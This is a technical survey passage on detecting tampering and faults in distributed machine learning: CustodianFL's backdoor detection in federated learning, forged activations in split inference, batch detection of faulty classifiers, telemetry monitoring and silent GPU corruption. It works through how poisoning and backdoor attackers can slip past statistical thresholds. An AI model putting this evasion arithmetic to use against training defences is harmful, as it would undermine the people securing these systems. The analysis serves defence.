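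Han and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 with ten devices against two attacks. In one, the attacker submits random parameters. In the other, called model replacement, the attacker tries to replace the global model with a backdoored one. They single out 0.5 as satisfactory in all cases, with a success rate of at least 93%. The rate was close to 100% for the random-parameter attack.

Raising the threshold can only make the check trigger more often. On the same set of models, a threshold of 0.9 therefore catches every attack that 0.5 catches, so any drop in its success rate must come from false alarms in clean rounds. The server makes 20 comparisons per round, and a single value below the threshold triggers the second stage. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of falling below the threshold, the second stage would run in 18% of clean rounds.

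The 93% success rate does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. In the 2023 account of the test, it is the share of rounds that the check classified correctly, and each round had a 40% chance of an attack by one of the ten devices. (The 2026 version gives the same 93% but reports four malicious devices.) Out of 100 rounds, about 40 would contain an attack and seven would be misclassified. If all seven were missed attacks, the check missed 17.5% of attacks. If all seven were false alarms, it flagged about 12% of clean rounds.

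### The three-sigma rule in a small group

In the second stage, the server measures the Euclidean distance from each new model to the previous global model. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances, and removes every model whose distance is greater than μ + λσ. In the first round, when there is no previous global model, it uses m-Krum to average the half of the models most similar to one another, and measures distances from that average.

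The three-sigma rule sets λ to 3. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, only about 0.13% of them are that far above the mean. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on this false-alarm rate,

P ≤ e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π)),

which comes to 0.15% at λ = 3. They argue that the distances should be roughly normal with 30 or more devices. For smaller groups they rely on earlier studies and on their own tests, most of which used ten.

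With ten devices, however, a plain three-sigma rule can't remove anyone. The suspect's own distance is part of the mean and the standard deviation, so a large outlier raises the threshold that it is supposed to exceed. Let n − 1 honest devices all have the same distance, and let one attacker's distance be larger by x. The mean is then x/n above the honest value, and the standard deviation (dividing by n − 1, as is usual for a sample) is x/√n. The attacker's distance above the mean, in standard deviations, is

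(x − x/n) / (x/√n) = (n − 1)/√n.

The attack size, x, cancels out. The result is 2.85 for ten devices and 3.02 for eleven, and any variation among the honest devices lowers it. For example, if nine devices have a distance of 10 and the tenth has a distance of 1,000,000, the mean is about 100,000 and the standard deviation is about 316,000. The threshold is then about 1,049,000, so the server keeps the tenth device's model.

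Several attackers hide each other even better. If k of the n devices are malicious, the most by which all k can exceed the mean is

√((n − k)(n − 1) / (nk))

standard deviations. With ten devices, that is 1.90 for two attackers, 1.45 for three and 1.16 for four. The next table shows the consequences for the values of λ that Han and colleagues tried. The false-alarm column assumes that the second stage runs on ten honest devices whose distances follow a normal distribution.

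| λ | Honest devices removed | Most attackers the rule can remove at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.04% | 1 |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0 |

CustodianFL's formulas have the same problem, because the pseudocode computes the mean and standard deviation over all the devices, including the suspects, and divides by n − 1. The method still works because it doesn't really use three sigma. In a test with four malicious devices out of ten, Han and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.5 and made that the default. They present this as an experimental finding, but the arithmetic explains much of it, because when λ is 1.5 or higher the rule can't remove all four attackers, whatever they send.

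Setting λ to 0.5 would be reckless in a group of honest devices, but it works well against a crude attack. If six honest models have distances around 10 and four malicious ones have distances around 100, the mean is 46, far above every honest model's distance. When the malicious devices submitted random parameters, the server removed all 400 malicious submissions over 100 rounds, with no false alarms, on each of the three tasks tested.

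For model replacement the result is harder to read. Han and colleagues score the second stage by

true flags / (true flags + false flags + all malicious submissions),

which is at most 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the score was at least 0.37 in every test. A score of 0.37 could mean that the server caught only 235 of the 400 malicious submissions and made no false alarms. It could also mean that the server caught all 400 and removed 281 of the 600 honest ones as well. An operator would need to know which.

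For label flipping, in which the attacker trains on wrong labels, CustodianFL sets λ to 2 and describes the result as "a tighter boundary". The boundary is actually looser, because a higher λ raises the threshold. This setting can work in the paper's test because only one device in ten was malicious. If there had been a second attacker at the same distance, neither would have been flagged.

Adding devices helps against a lone attacker, but not if the share of attackers stays the same. In a very large group with a malicious share p, attackers at equal distances can exceed the mean by at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations. This limit is 3 when p is 10% and 1.22 when p is 40%, so a three-sigma cutoff can't remove all the attackers if they make up 10% or more of the group, even among a million devices.

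The server could set the threshold better by comparing each device with the mean and standard deviation of the others. This solves the problem for one attacker but not for two, since each would remain in the other's reference group. Using the median and a measure of spread that ignores extremes, as Sentinel does, protects against larger groups of attackers.

The same weakness can appear when a detector compares models instead of devices. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) trains several copies of a small language model, each on a different random subset of devices, and flags a pair of copies if the distance between them exceeds that round's mean by some multiple of the standard deviation. The main tests used three copies, which gives only three distances. If one copy goes wrong, it is far from both of the others, so two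 of the three distances are large. These two can't both exceed the mean by more than about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations, depending on whether the standard deviation formula divides by two or three, so a higher multiple would miss at least one of them. A second signal, a sudden rise in a copy's loss compared with its own past, doesn't have this limit.

Behfar and Mortier report AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a good AUC doesn't show that the rule would raise a flag. In simulations with 100 devices, AUC peaked at about 0.8 for attacks that enlarge the gradients, then fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. It was 0.65 to 0.7 for backdoors and 0.3 to 0.45 for attacks that drift slowly.

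### What a second stage does to the errors

CustodianFL's first stage is what makes its low λ tolerable. If the server ran the second stage in every round, it would remove about three of ten honest models each time nobody attacked. If the first stage lets only 12% of clean rounds through, which is the worst case consistent with the 93% success rate, the average share of honest models removed falls from 31% to about 3.6%. (This assumes that honest distances look the same in the rounds that trigger the check as in the others.)

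The cost is in missed compromises. To catch an attack, both stages have to work, so

overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 on the attacks that reach it.

At the other extreme of the 93% figure, the first stage misses 17.5% of attacks. These never reach the second stage, so overall recall can't exceed 82.5%. An operator who worries more about missed attacks than false alarms should raise γ and accept that the second stage will run more often. But that increases the overhead of a λ of 0.5, so the two settings have to be chosen together.

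One unusual honest device can undo much of the benefit. Suppose a hospital's data always puts its model below the similarity threshold. The server then runs the second stage in every round and will probably remove that hospital's model each time because it is far from the global one. The server also tests the other hospitals' models each time, which the first stage was supposed to avoid.

### The experiments, and the runs without an attack

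Han and colleagues tested the whole method on image classifiers and on a small text model trained on Shakespeare. In the default setup, ten devices trained a small network on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided unevenly among them. The researchers compared the method with five existing defences, including m-Krum, under four attacks (random parameters, all-zero parameters, label flipping and model replacement).

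With one malicious device in ten, CustodianFL came closer than any of the other defences to the accuracy of a run without attacks. Its accuracy also held up with two or four attackers, with up to 100 devices, and when the attackers struck in only some of the 100 rounds. m-Krum failed altogether on the Shakespeare task, and Han and colleagues suggest this was because it discarded models needed for training.

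They also ran a trial on 20 real machines, mostly Windows computers, five of which submitted random parameters. The machines trained a very simple classifier of handwritten digits for ten rounds in 221 seconds, and the detector limited the damage. The trial is a useful check that the software runs on ordinary hardware, but submitting random parameters is about the easiest attack to detect.

There is little evidence on clean training, despite the emphasis on it. Accuracy with ten honest devices was similar to accuracy with two or four attackers. Han and colleagues don't report how often the second stage ran unnecessarily or how many honest models it removed. Accuracy is not a substitute for these figures, because a model may learn almost as well when the server occasionally drops three of its ten contributions.

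The 2026 version adds a variant to defend against attackers who know how the detector works. Since every device receives the global model, such an attacker can design its own model to stay within the similarity threshold. The server therefore replaces past models with a reference built from the current round, which the attacker can't see in advance. To build it, the server scales down oversized models, uses m-Krum to pick half of the models, and averages those. It also compares all the parameters instead of one layer. With 40% of devices malicious, accuracy again stayed close to that of a clean run in tests with ten and thirty devices.

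This variant no longer compares a device with its own history, and it depends more on an honest majority. If the attackers' models resemble each other more than the honest ones do, which is likely when honest devices have very different data, m-Krum may pick the attackers' models for the reference.

### A proof that the aggregator ran the check

A server that can remove contributions could drop a competitor's model and blame the detector, or skip the check to save money. CustodianFL therefore has the server produce a zkSNARK, the kind of short proof that FlashProve uses, to show the devices that it ran both stages correctly. The proof keeps the other devices' models and the thresholds secret.

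Most of the calculation is multiplications and sums, which are easy to prove. Square roots are harder because the proof system works with whole numbers. The server supplies the root x of a number y, and the proof confirms only that x² ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)². The proof uses the same random-vector shortcut as ZORRO for matrix multiplication.

Han and colleagues measured the cost for ten devices on a rented machine with 16 processor cores:

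| Model | Proving stage 1 | Proving stage 2 | Total | Checking the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image network | 12 s | 21 s | 33 s | 3 ms |
| Text model | 34 s | 62 s | 96 s | 3 ms |
| Larger image network (ResNet-56) | 37 s | 63 s | 100 s | 3 ms |

Each proof is 128 bytes, so even a weak device can download and check it. The bottleneck is the server's work, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The published proving times cover only the second-to-last layer. For the small image network, the first-stage calculation has 60 steps per parameter, which is consistent with three multiplications for each pairing of ten devices with two references. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof over all 1.2 million would take 151 times as long, or about 83 minutes per round. The variant against informed attackers needs all the parameters, so the published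 times don't apply to it.

A valid proof shows that the server followed the rule, but not that the rule is effective. A server with ten devices could secretly set λ to 3, prove that it ran the second stage correctly, and never remove anyone. Publishing the thresholds would prevent this, but it would also help attackers. The proof must also be tied to the models that the devices sent, or the server could run the check correctly on invented ones. ZORRO does this with fingerprints of the parameters, but the 2026 version of CustodianFL doesn't describe an equivalent.

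### From whole models to shards

CustodianFL doesn't support vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different facts about the same people and usually different parts of the model. Both of its stages need models with matching parameters, so it doesn't work with most sharded systems either.

Replicas of one pipeline stage meet this condition. An aggregator could compare their parameter updates, which Sentinel leaves unchecked, much as CustodianFL compares whole models. But it would need a different threshold rule. With eight replicas, as in Sentinel's main tests, a lone attacker can exceed the mean by at most 2.47 standard deviations, and three attackers cannot all exceed it by more than 1.21. A λ of 1 could catch all three, but would remove about one honest device in six whenever the second stage ran on a healthy group.

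The aggregator would also have to allow for the cascading effect, because an honest device that receives bad activations computes a bad update and looks like an outlier among its replicas. In federated learning this can't happen within a round, because devices train separately. The aggregator could use Sentinel's taint labels to exclude such an update without counting it against the device.

Different stages of a model can't be compared the way replicas can. Layers 5 and 9 of a language model may have the same number of parameters, but the thousandth parameter of one has no particular relation to the thousandth of the other. Two honest stages could have a cosine similarity near zero, so a low value wouldn't be evidence that either was compromised.

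Only the comparison with a device's own past applies to a single pipeline. A trusted machine could keep each stage's previous parameters and flag a stage that suddenly changes direction. It would have no replicas to use for a second check, so it would have to repeat the flagged stage's work to find out whether the flag was a false alarm.

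## Edge inference: telling tampering from noise and weak devices

During inference, a trained model's parameters don't change, so there are no updates to compare, and a wrong answer takes effect at once. The devices sharing this work are often cameras, drones or hobby computers at the edge of the network, near the source of the data. Even uncompromised devices are unreliable, because their radio links are noisy, their models are small and their processors overheat. A detector can examine the activations a device sends, its final answers, or its processor's temperature and load, but any of these can look abnormal without tampering.

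### Activations sent over a noisy link

In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) split an image classifier between a small device and a nearby server, as in split learning. The device runs the classifier up to a layer called the cut point, then sends its activations to the server over a wireless link. With the cut point at layer 20 of the classifier VGG19, the device sends 14 × 14 × 512 numbers per image, or about 100,000.

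The attacker intercepts these activations on the link and replaces them with forged ones. It generates the forgeries with its own neural network, so they look ordinary but lead the server to a wrong answer. The server can't rely on low confidence to expose the forgery, because VGG19 often gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

Noise on the link also changes the numbers. Yousefi and Debroy model it with a symmetric alpha-stable distribution, defined by its characteristic function

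φ(u) = exp(−κ|u|^α).

Here κ sets the scale of the noise and α sets how often extreme values occur. At α = 2 the noise follows a bell curve, under which a disturbance of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three. At α = 1.2, a large disturbance is only about 2.3 times rarer than one half its size. The model also sets the share of images that the noise affects and the share of numbers it hits in those images:

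| Noise level | α | Images affected | Numbers hit per affected image | Change in VGG19's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 1.8 | 15% | 0.5% | none |
| Moderate | 1.6 | 30% | 1% | −0.16 points |
| Severe | 1.4 | 30% | 10% | −0.57 points |
| Extreme | 1.2 | 50% | 15% | −8.29 points |

The classifier works well except under extreme noise, but a detector that doesn't account for noise raises many false alarms. In a preliminary test by Yousefi and Debroy, such a detector's recall stayed at about 95% when traffic went from clean to noisy, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 30.1%.

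### A detector that expects spikes

The detector uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the 100,000 activations to 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. It learns only from honest traffic, so it should rebuild ordinary activations well and forged ones badly. The detector measures both the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and how far the 128 numbers are from their usual range.

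One large spike of noise can distort both measures. Yousefi and Debroy therefore add two that resist spikes, the median gap and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the gaps from their own median. More than half of the numbers would have to be corrupted before the MAD became unreliable. An invented example with five gaps shows the difference:

| Gaps between original and rebuilt numbers | Reconstruction error | Median | MAD |
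| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| One noise spike: 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 250,030 | 3 | 1 |
| All gaps doubled: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 220 | 6 | 2 |

The spike has a huge effect on the reconstruction error and none on the other two measures. A forgery that slightly disturbs all the numbers changes all three measures, so using the measures together can distinguish it from the spike.

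The detector uses a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns from normal examples only, to draw a boundary around the four measurements of honest traffic. The device sends this traffic during an initial period that Yousefi and Debroy assume is free of attacks. If the link is noisy during that period, the boundary allows for the noise. The detector has no formula that raises its threshold as noise increases, so if the link gets noisier later, false alarms will probably increase until the operator collects new traffic.

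### Where the noise wins

The main tests used 4,000 sets of activations, 1,200 of them forged. Yousefi and Debroy plot the false-alarm and detection rates separately for the image classifier VGG19, but their tables give balanced accuracy. Subtracting balanced accuracy from 100% gives the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which would be 50% for a detector that guessed at random. AlexNet and MobileNet are also image classifiers. The attack strength is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

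| Model and cut point | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 15.5% | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 18.0% | 41.2% | 46.3% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 16.9% | 25.4% | 41.2% |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 16.6% | 7.1% | 10.4% |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 15.2% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

Under extreme noise, the detector can hardly distinguish forged activations from honest ones for VGG19 cut at layer 20 or AlexNet cut at layer 10. For AlexNet, it does almost as badly under severe noise. The 27.1% result for VGG19 under severe noise may depend on a favourable threshold, because the AUC was only 0.56, little better than guessing.

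MobileNet cut at layers 40 and 50 is an exception, since the detector still worked there under extreme noise. At layer 40, it did better under severe noise than under moderate noise. More noise shouldn't make the task easier, so the gap is probably due to chance differences between tests.

The cut point can matter more than the noise. With VGG19 under severe noise, the average error was below 2% at layers 12, 16 and 18, but 27.1% at layer 20. Yousefi and Debroy explain that forgeries at earlier layers differ more from honest activations. The attack results support this, since the attack at layer 12 succeeded on 77% of images even at strength zero, when the attacker's network only compresses and rebuilds the honest activations. The rebuilt copy was inaccurate enough to make the answer wrong, and that inaccuracy also makes it easier to detect. With MobileNet, however, noise did the most harm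 at the earliest cut point in the table, so an operator would have to test each model separately.

A version of the detector without the noise measures did much worse. Its results for VGG19 under severe noise imply that it missed almost all attacks at strength 0.8, whereas ignoring the noise in the preliminary test caused false alarms. The difference may be because a boundary drawn around clean traffic excludes noisy honest activations, while one drawn around noisy traffic is wide enough to include the forgeries.

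If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 15.5% and the attacker forges 1% of the activations, only about 5% of the flagged activations are forged. Detection takes only 6.5 to 47 milliseconds per image on a server with a workstation graphics card, but each model and cut point needs its own autoencoder.

Yousefi and Debroy reject fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, as too burdensome for small devices. A message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key, takes far less work and would expose any change made between the device and the server. Digital networks routinely detect damaged packets and resend them, so some of the link noise would show up as delay instead of wrong numbers. But a compromised device would attach a valid tag to its own forged activations, so the server still needs a detector that examines the activations themselves.

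### Why a batch reveals what one answer cannot

A detector that is often wrong about single images can still give good evidence about a device over many images. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) applies this idea to final answers. Several devices answer the same yes-or-no question, and a central node takes the majority answer. Each device has its own small classifier, so honest devices can disagree, whereas honest replicas of one shard would give nearly identical outputs for the same input.

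Suppose four honest devices are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All four agree on only about 25% of questions (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), so at least two disagree on the other 75% even though none is compromised. A wrong answer from an honest device looks the same as one that an attacker has flipped, so a single question can't separate the two. Over a batch of questions, however, a device that flips answers should disagree with the others more often.

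The detector has to compare devices with one another, because counting how often each one answers yes wouldn't help. If the right answer is yes half the time, flipping answers at random still leaves about half of them as yes.

Shicht and Cassuto's simplest method, which they call the blind detector, needs no earlier data. It compares each device's answer with the majority of the other devices, adds up the disagreements over the batch and names the device with the most. For four devices with 70% accuracy, their formulas give these averages over 200 questions:

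| Share of answers that the bad device flips | Its disagreements | Disagreements of each honest device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77 | 77 |
| 20% | 86 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 84 |
| 100% | 123 | 91 |

Each device's count typically varies by about seven by chance. A device that flips 20% of its answers therefore often goes undetected, and the detector flags an honest device instead. Honest devices' counts also rise, because the bad device sometimes changes the majority answer.

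The blind detector has no threshold, so it always flags a device, even when all of them are healthy. If it is used to decide whether anything is wrong, it raises a false alarm on every healthy batch.

### Using the devices' normal agreement

The other two methods use records of how often each pair of devices agrees when both are healthy. Let this rate be p. If one of the two starts flipping a share ε of its answers, the pair's agreement falls to

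(1 − 2ε)p + ε = p − ε(2p − 1).

Dividing the drop by 2p − 1 therefore gives an estimate of ε. The detector averages this estimate over each device's pairs. The bad device's average should be ε. An honest device has only one affected pair, the one with the bad device, so its average should be ε/(M − 1), where M is the number of devices. With five devices and ε at 20%, the expected scores are 20% for the bad device and 5% for each honest one.

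This method also always names a device. The last method calculates how much better the batch fits the agreement rates just observed than the normal rates, and flags the worst-fitting device only if the difference exceeds a threshold. The normal rates must come from a time when every device was healthy, as with Sentinel's warm-up.

Tampering can lower the agreement between devices only slightly. Two devices with 80% accuracy normally agree on 68% of questions. If one flips 10% of its answers, they agree on 64.4%. Over 500 questions, chance alone moves the agreement rate by about two points, so one pair gives weak evidence. Shicht and Cassuto simulated this method with five such devices and batches of 500 and 1,000 questions. They show that a lower threshold reduces missed compromises, but they don't report how often each threshold flags honest devices.

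A test of the blind detector on real classifiers used four neural networks trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. In each batch of 100 to 300 images, one network flipped some of its answers, and the central node ignored whichever network the detector flagged. When the share of flipped answers was high enough, accuracy came close to the accuracy with an ideal detector that always identified the bad network. Without detection, accuracy fell steadily as the share increased.

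Using four networks hides the loss of accuracy that a false alarm can cause. When four devices split two against two, the central node picks an answer at random, so four equally accurate, independent devices are exactly as accurate as three. At 70% accuracy per device, both groups get 78.4% of answers right. Ignoring one honest device at random would therefore not change the accuracy of a group of four, but it would reduce the accuracy of a group of five from 83.7% to 78.4%.

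The theory behind these methods assumes that only one device is bad and that it flips answers at random. It also assumes that the devices are equally accurate and that their errors are independent, conditional on the right answer. An attacker who flips only the answers that matter to it could do serious damage while hardly changing the total.

### How many known answers are enough

The test is simpler when the operator knows the right answers. Suppose a healthy device gets 10% of answers wrong, and the operator wants to catch one that gets 30% wrong. The operator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula

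n ≥ ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

The healthy and faulty error rates are p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.3. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282 are the points on a bell curve that leave 5% and 10% in the tail. This gives

n ≥ ((0.494 + 0.587) / 0.2)² = 29.2,

or 30 inputs.

The formula is approximate because errors come in whole numbers. With 30 inputs, flagging at six or more errors gives 7.3% false alarms and 7.7% misses, while flagging at seven or more gives 2.6% and 16%. The smallest batch that meets both targets is 33 inputs. Flagging at seven or more errors then gives 4.2% false alarms and 9.4% misses.

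The next table applies the formula to other cases, always with a 10% miss rate:

| Healthy error rate | Faulty error rate | False alarms | Source of the right answers | Inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | Known | 30 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.1% | Known | 58 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | Known | 102 |
| 10% | 11% | 5% | Known | about 8,000 |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | Majority of three peers, each wrong 10% of the time | 36 |
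| 10% | 30% | 5% | Majority of three peers, each wrong 30% of the time | 143 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% takes less than twice as many test inputs. This is worthwhile for an operator with many devices, because at a 5% rate, 100 healthy devices would produce about five false alarms per batch. Small changes are much harder to catch. Detecting a device that corrupts one extra answer in 100 would take about 8,000 test inputs, and a backdoor would never show up if none of those inputs contained its trigger.

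The operator can get known answers by mixing labelled test inputs into normal traffic or by recomputing a sample of the work. The device must not be able to recognise these inputs.

The test measures how often a device is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. A classifier that is normally wrong 10% of the time reaches a 30% error rate if an attacker flips a quarter of its answers at random (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%). An honest device with a small model or a dirty camera could have the same error rate. The device's past results can help distinguish these cases, because a weak device will have had a high error rate from the start, while a sudden rise points to tampering or a new fault.

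### Using the peers' majority as the answer

Without known answers, the operator can count how often a device disagrees with the majority of its peers. Let e be the device's error rate and m the majority's. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

e(1 − m) + m(1 − e) = e + m − 2em.

If three peers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong on 2.8% of questions. A healthy device then disagrees with the majority 12.2% of the time and a faulty one 31.1%. The gap is almost as wide as before, and 36 inputs are enough to tell the two apart. If each peer is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong on 21.6% of questions. The disagreement rates are then 27.3% and 38.6%, and the operator needs 143 inputs.

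Shared errors make these calculations unreliable. If every device misreads the same blurred images, the majority is wrong too, and the disagreement count misses those errors. The operator also has to estimate the healthy disagreement rate from records of the devices working normally, because it can't be worked out from accuracy alone. This is why Shicht and Cassuto's more advanced methods require such records.

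The comparison also needs an honest majority. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), a study of how to combine answers when some are corrupted, assumes this majority for every question. If the majority is hostile, asking more questions only makes the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Temperature and processor load

A monitor can also watch how hard a device is working instead of checking its answers. *Edge Intelligence on Command*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu (Kuchida, 2025), tested this on devices training models on images, some of which were poisoned, meaning that someone had altered the pictures or their labels. The thesis didn't test devices that were only answering questions, so its results apply only indirectly to edge inference.

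The first experiment used one Raspberry Pi 4 and a phone with a thermal camera. When 20% of the images had a black patch, the Pi ran 5.3 °C hotter on average than with clean images. Training took 18% to 22% longer with poisoned data.

In a larger experiment, ten connected Raspberry Pi 4s trained together to classify pictures of rubbish. Kuchida tried four kinds of poisoning (blurred images, covered images, wrong labels and hidden messages) on one, four, seven or all ten devices. Software on each device recorded its processor load, memory use and temperature. A thermostat kept the room at about 23 °C, because weather changes could otherwise have looked like poisoning. Outdoors, direct sunlight might easily warm a device by more than 5 °C.

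Kuchida summarises these readings with a change-point index. An algorithm counts the moments when a reading shifts to a new level or becomes more or less variable, and the index is that count divided by the training time. Kuchida measures the index when the device is idle (I) and when it trains on clean data (C), then sets the threshold T = |I − C|. A later index X has the score |X − T|, and Kuchida flags the device if this score exceeds T.

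This rule can flag healthy devices. Suppose a device has two changes a minute when idle and six during clean training, so T is 4. During normal training its score is |6 − 4| = 2, and it passes until its index exceeds 8. But if the idle rate is four a minute, T is 2 and the normal training score is |6 − 2| = 4. That exceeds T, so the rule flags the device even though it is behaving normally. This happens whenever the clean-training rate is higher than the idle rate but less than twice as high.

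For the main detection results, Kuchida instead trained standard classifiers to recognise poisoned devices from these readings. Using the new index alone, the best one was right 77% of the time in federated learning and 81% in split learning. Adding the shared model's accuracy and loss, along with the raw number of changes, raised the federated figure to 87%. On a second set of images, two classifiers scored 81% and 78% with the index alone, but a third scored only 52%, so accuracy depends heavily on the classifier.

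The thesis doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to work out the precision. Accuracy on new devices could also be lower than reported. Kuchida treated every training round from every device as a separate example and used 80% of them to train the classifier. Unless the split kept each session entirely in the training set or the test set, the classifier could have learned to recognise a particular device or session.

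The index doesn't always rise with poisoning, either. In one trial, seven of the ten devices had 30% of their images blurred, yet their average index was no higher than that of the clean devices. The variance of their readings was about 15% higher, but a threshold on the average would have missed the poisoned devices.

It is also unclear why some of the poisoning affected the readings. The hidden messages changed only the last binary digit of each colour value, which is invisible to the eye and shouldn't make training much harder. Yet this poisoning had the strongest link with the index in federated learning. The altered image files might have taken a different amount of work to load. If so, the detector picked up a side effect that an attacker could avoid.

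Kuchida found that up to 12 small background tasks on a Raspberry Pi did not prevent detection, but warned that a phone's ordinary activity could cause false alarms. Healthy devices also differ. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021) describes a dataset for identifying Raspberry Pi models by how long they take to run a simple function. A monitor therefore needs a separate baseline for each type of device, and possibly for each device.

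Telemetry might be most useful against devices that skip their work, because an idle processor is cooler and less busy than one running a model. Many other kinds of tampering would leave the readings almost unchanged. A neural network usually does the same number of multiplications whatever its parameters are, so a backdoored shard of the same size produces about the same load as a clean one. Kuchida's image classifier needed about 200 million operations, and flipping its final answer would add only one more. Tampering on the wireless link, as in Yousefi and Debroy's tests, happens after the device has finished its work, so it wouldn't affect the processor. Kuchida also assumes that attackers can't interfere with the monitoring, but an attacker who controls the whole device could report normal readings.

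## Silent hardware faults in shards of a training run

One company usually owns all the devices in a data centre, so silent data corruption is a more likely problem there than sabotage. Large models train on accelerators, mostly GPUs, which do many multiplications at once. Error-correcting codes protect the numbers in memory but don't check the arithmetic, so a wrong result can go unnoticed.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty. One result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU nearly always returned this value, but occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

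Telemetry is little help in finding silent faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and found that their temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Testing before deployment isn't enough either, because only a quarter of the faults appeared in those tests, and 40% first appeared after about a year of use.

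The faults are rare on any one chip, but a large run encounters them regularly. In 2023, Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption would affect its training every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar rate from Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), these made up 1.4% of that run's unexpected GPU interruptions. More recently, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs.

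Tensor parallelism spreads an error within a single layer, because the all-reduce gives every GPU in the group the same wrong total. A monitor therefore has to check each GPU's partial result before the all-reduce. The error can spread further when replicas average their gradients. With 100 replicas, averaging shrinks a modest error in one replica to a hundredth of its size, but a single infinite value makes the average infinite.

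### Faulty machines beside healthy ones

Most earlier experiments simulated hardware faults. Ma and colleagues instead used 15 machines, or nodes, that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. Some had initially passed the tests and failed only after being used for training. The team paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both at the same time. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, as *Verde* does, so any difference between their results was a hardware error.

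After one error, though, the two nodes are working on different numbers, so their later results differ too. To separate new errors from the consequences of old ones, Ma and colleagues repeatedly copied the correct numbers from the healthy node to the faulty one. They did this at two of the three levels.

The smallest of the three levels they studied was the submodule. Each layer of the model has two submodules: an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The nodes compared the output of every submodule before the tensor-parallel addition, and the faulty node then continued from the correct values. At the second level, each node completed a full training step before the comparison. The team measured the error in the gradient, then overwrote the faulty node's parameters so that both nodes started the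 next step from the same model. At the third level, the faulty node trained without corrections.

Results from five of the nodes show how much the faults varied:

| Node | Wrong numbers in the attention output | Largest gradient error in any step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |
| 2 | none | 0.2% |

The last column gives the size of the error as a share of the size of the correct gradient. It was at most 5.1% on all 15 nodes, although individual numbers could be far off. In one case on node 11, the wrong numbers in an attention output were off by an average of 318 times the correct value.

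Node 14 made almost no errors at the first level, yet its gradients were wrong in every step at the second. Ma and colleagues suggest that faults were rarer at the first level because the constant comparisons kept the accelerators less busy. Error rates also fell when Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, so close inspection can make a fault harder to detect.

### Damage under a normal loss curve

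When Ma and colleagues trained without corrections, the loss curves of all the faulty nodes looked identical to the healthy node's, but their parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. Node 13 made no errors for its first 450 steps, but then its model began to drift quickly too.

Most of the models drifted at about the same speed, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly triggers the drift by nudging the model onto a different path, and ordinary training then widens the gap.

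Hardware errors can send training down a different path without making the final model worse. The team also fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion parameters on several sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, one of these sets, just changing the order of the training data altered 6.7% of the model's answers. Hardware errors altered a smaller share on every faulty node except node 6. There, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the final model got every question wrong, while the model trained on the healthy node got 90.8% right. Loss spikes on other nodes came earlier, and those models recovered.

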